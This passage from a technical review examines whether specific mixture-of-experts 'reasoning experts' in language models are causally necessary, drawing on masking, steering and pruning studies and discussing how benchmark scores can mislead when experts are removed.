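No published experiment seems to have removed the experts that rank highest on thinking tokens and compared the damage with that from removing equally active experts picked at random. The claim that reasoning fails without the top-ranked experts therefore appears not to have been tested directly, though two studies from 2026 come close.

*TempoMoE* (2026) identifies "fast-thinking" and "slow-thinking" experts in three reasoning models that also process images: Kimi-VL, Qwen3-VL and ERNIE-4.5-VL. Masking the slow-thinking experts shortened the output in all three, and masking the fast-thinking ones lengthened it. These opposite effects are evidence against general damage, which would be expected to change the length in the same direction each time. But length is a crude measure of reasoning, because an expert whose removal shortens the output might carry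 out inferences or might only make the model more likely to write "wait".

The same study is a second independent test of RICE. Its own method was more accurate than RICE in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but used fewer tokens in only 10 of them.

The other study, by Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, does include a comparison with random experts. They used their lists of experts for planning, reflection and other kinds of step, described earlier, to steer four models on four benchmarks, with settings chosen on separate development problems. Steering reduced the number of tokens in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of 30.4%. Accuracy stayed the same or rose in 14 of them and fell by at most half a point in the other two. Intervening on random experts instead increased the number of tokens in 14 of the 16 combinations and often reduced accuracy.

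Steering saved the most tokens on easier problems, with average savings of 43.2% on MATH500 and AICrypto, compared with 24.9% on AIME and GPQA Diamond. This fits the authors' explanation that steering reduces repeated checking of an answer the model already has. Steering also saved more tokens than a prompt asking for brevity in every combination.

This is the best evidence so far that experts chosen from reasoning text influence the reasoning. The strength of the comparison depends on whether the random experts were about as active as the chosen ones, because disturbing a rarely used expert is a different kind of change. The result is evidence about when a model stops checking, but it is only weak evidence about which experts produce the solution. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng themselves write that associations with behaviour "do not by themselves establish what an expert causally controls".

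One of the four models, Qwen3.6, was released in 2026, and its output fell by up to 63.3%. The idea of steering reasoning through experts has therefore carried over to a newer generation, but RICE itself has no comparable test on a 2026 model. *TempoMoE* and Do, Le and Tran both ran it on models from 2025.

### How other experts fill in

When a researcher bars an expert from selection, the next in rank takes its place and the router rescales the weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, calculate the combined effect for a single removal:

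$$\text{damage}_i = \frac{\lVert w_i(f_i - c) - w_r(f_r - c) \rVert}{1 - w_i + w_r}$$

Here *c* is the layer's original output, *f* is an expert's output, *w* is its weight, *i* is the removed expert and *r* is the replacement. The replacement's weight is its score divided by the total score of the originally selected experts.

In the earlier example of a layer with four experts, A's output of (10, 0) and B's output of (0, 5) combine to give (6, 2). If A is removed and not replaced, the layer produces B's output of (0, 5), which is 6.7 away from the original. But the router would normally replace A with C, which it had not selected before and whose score is 0.3 against B's 0.6. Suppose C does nearly the same job as A and outputs (9, 0). B and C then get weights of 0.67 and 0.33, and the layer produces (3, 3.3), which is 3.3 away from the original, about half the distance without a replacement.

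An expert's contribution (its weight times the length of its output) doesn't determine how much removing it hurts. Song and Zheng prove this with a small example. Three experts with equal weights and outputs of 8, 3 and 10 average 7. Removing the 8 changes the average least, by 0.5, even though 3 is the smallest output. Changing the 10 to −10 leaves all the lengths the same, but removing the 3 then changes the average least.

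A layer can usually lose most of its active experts with little effect on the model's predictions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the most heavily weighted experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time, at 500 positions in Wikipedia text. With seven of the eight active experts removed, the median rise in prediction loss was below 0.02 in every layer tested, so the correct next token typically became at most about 2% less probable. The average rise was also small in five of the six layers.

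In layer 15, the last one, however, removing the experts raised the average loss by 0.43 but barely changed the median. At the worst-affected 5% of positions, the loss rose by more than 2.6, which cuts the probability of the correct token to less than a tenth of what it was. A few positions therefore depended heavily on the removed experts, while most didn't. Reasoning might have the same pattern, with one or two important steps among thousands of easy tokens. Averaging the loss over the whole text would then hide the damage.

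### Removing half the experts or more

Engineers prune experts on a much larger scale to make models fit into less memory. Their results show how many experts a model can lose and still reason, but not what happens when it loses the most important ones, because engineers try to remove those that matter least.

Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, pruned Qwen3-235B using its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, including the reasoning. Their method chooses the experts in each layer as a group, looking for the set that best reproduces the layer's original output. It then adjusts the weights inside the remaining experts to make up for the missing ones. These are the scores on MATH-500, where the full model with 128 experts per layer gets 97.6%:

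| Experts kept in each layer | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Most frequently selected | 0.1% | 0.3% | 93.2% |
| Largest average contribution when selected | 84.1% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Chosen as a group | 91.9% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Chosen as a group, then adjusted | 94.7% | 96.1% | 96.5% |

The adjusted model kept 97% of its original score with three quarters of its experts removed. It lost more on programming problems, where its score fell from 66.7% to 56.2% with 48 experts per layer.

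The selection frequency row is the most relevant to finding reasoning experts. Keeping the 64 most frequently selected experts worked well, but a model with only the top 48 solved almost nothing. Some experts ranked 49th to 64th by frequency must therefore be essential, at least when so many others are missing. Models that kept 48 experts chosen by the other methods solved more than nine problems in ten, so the failure came from using frequency to choose the experts.

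Li and Liu (2026), in *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training*, seem to disagree, because frequency did well in their comparison. They removed half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, replaced them with slightly altered copies of the remaining experts, and trained the model on mathematics. Training without this change gave an average of 37.9% on six competitions. Choosing which experts to keep by frequency raised the average by 4.8 points, compared with 2.5 points for the length of their output vectors and 5.2 for length times routing weight.

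The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Li and Liu kept 64 of 128 experts, a level at which selecting experts by frequency also worked for Markovic-Voronov and colleagues. Li and Liu's training could also repair mistakes in the selection, so their comparison shows which experts are a good starting point for training, not necessarily which ones the original model depends on.

Song and Zheng tested four recent models, including Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both from 2026. With half the experts gone, competition mathematics held up far better than knowledge of academic subjects, measured with a test called SuperGPQA:

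| Model | AIME 2026, full | AIME 2026, half | SuperGPQA, full | SuperGPQA, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 31.7% | 30.8% | 38.5% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 76.3% | 75.0% | 62.8% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9% | 78.8% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Hy3 | 82.9% | 92.3% | 64.7% | 46.3% |

Reasoning may need fewer experts than factual knowledge does, but the results don't establish this because Song and Zheng ranked the experts on 2,048 examples that included mathematics. This protects the experts that mathematics uses, but so few examples can't cover the 285 disciplines in SuperGPQA.

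The gains of about ten points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3 are also suspicious, because removing experts is very unlikely to have made the models better at mathematics. The full models may sometimes have reached the output limit before they finished, while the pruned ones wrote shorter answers.

### When a lower score doesn't mean lost reasoning

A benchmark gives credit for a correct final answer in the right form. To earn it, a model has to write coherent text, stop reasoning at some point and put the answer where the grading software checks. Removing experts can damage any of these abilities.

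Random pruning probably destroys the model's ability to write at all. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues removed a random quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it solved none of the programming problems. When they instead removed the quarter selected least often, it solved 61.4%, compared with 60.6% for the full model. A score of zero is not evidence of lost reasoning in particular if the model can no longer form sentences, so a researcher who removes thinking experts should also check how well the model predicts ordinary text.

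Stopping is the clearest case. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) cut the reasoning model Ornith-1.5-122B from 256 experts per layer to 64 and compared it with the full model on 120 programming problems. He stored both at the same low numerical precision so that only the missing experts could explain the difference.

| | Solved | Reached the token limit | Of these, stuck in a loop |
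|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 107 | 11 | 0 |
| A quarter of the experts | 71 | 44 | 44 |

The pruned model solved 36 fewer problems. In 44 cases it repeated a passage word for word until it reached the limit. Only about five of its failures were complete but wrong answers.

Part of the loss was recoverable without restoring any experts. A setting that makes recently used words less likely raised the number of problems solved from 71 to 86. It helped less on another set of problems, where the gain could have been due to chance. On 130 new problems, the pruned model with this setting solved 89 at the first attempt. When Jha also had the software stop and restart any answer that began to loop, with up to three attempts in total, the model solved 104. Only answers that had looped or run out of space were retried, so the model could not retry an answer just because it was wrong. The pruned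 model could therefore still do the reasoning for at least 15 problems that it had first failed to finish.

Looping can still be a symptom of weaker reasoning, since a model that can't find the next step may repeat the last one. Jha also trained small corrections to the remaining experts and restored two experts per layer, which raised the score from 104 to 116. He designed these changes to stop the loops, but they removed more wrong answers than loops, so some of the loss came from errors in the solutions.

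Milder pruning changes how models finish more subtly. Song and Zheng had Qwen3.6 solve programming problems with thinking switched off and an 8,192-token limit. After they removed half its experts, the share of answers that reached the limit rose from 16.0% to 25.8%, but fewer than 1% of those were loops. With other pruning scores, the model also wrote stray closing thinking markers more often, in up to 68.5 of every 10,000 answers. Removing experts can therefore disturb the markers themselves, though this is rare. If an expert mainly helps the model use the thinking markers correctly, removing it could lower accuracy because the grading software can't find the answer.

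Do, Le and Tran's results contain a likely example of such a failure. With RICE, the Qwen3-30B Thinking model got 20.4% of the GPQA chemistry questions right, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many of them.

### When an unchanged score doesn't mean an idle expert

If two experts can each do the same job, removing one at a time would make both look unnecessary, even though the model needs at least one of them. Song and Zheng's formulas confirm that the damage from removing several experts isn't simply the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Two experts' contributions can reinforce or cancel each other, and the researcher may also have removed the expert that would have replaced one of them.

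Adjusting the remaining experts makes the results even harder to interpret. Qwen3-235B gained 2.8 points from this adjustment with a quarter of its experts, which shows that the remaining experts can learn to do some of the missing work, but not that the removed experts did none before.

Li and Liu found that redundancy also depends on training. They trained a model on mathematics in the ordinary way, then removed the half of its experts with the smallest average contribution. These experts had received roughly 40% of the routing, yet the average score fell only from 37.9% to 37.7%. Removing half of the experts from their reorganised model, which had the same number of experts and the same training data, lowered the score from 43.0% to 38.0%.

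A high selection frequency in the first model therefore did not show that the experts mattered as a group. This also means that a removal result for DeepSeek-R1 may not hold for another model with the same design, or even for R1 after further training.

These problems make a removal test harder to interpret, but a useful one would still take fairly little work. Song and Zheng have published lists of the experts that their pruned models kept. Someone could calculate marker scores for the full Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and check whether its top experts are among the half that Song and Zheng removed. If they are, and the pruned model still solves as many problems with thinking switched on, reasoning doesn't depend on those experts. If they survived, the next step would be to remove them one at a time and then together, and compare the results with removing other experts that run equally often at the same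 marker.
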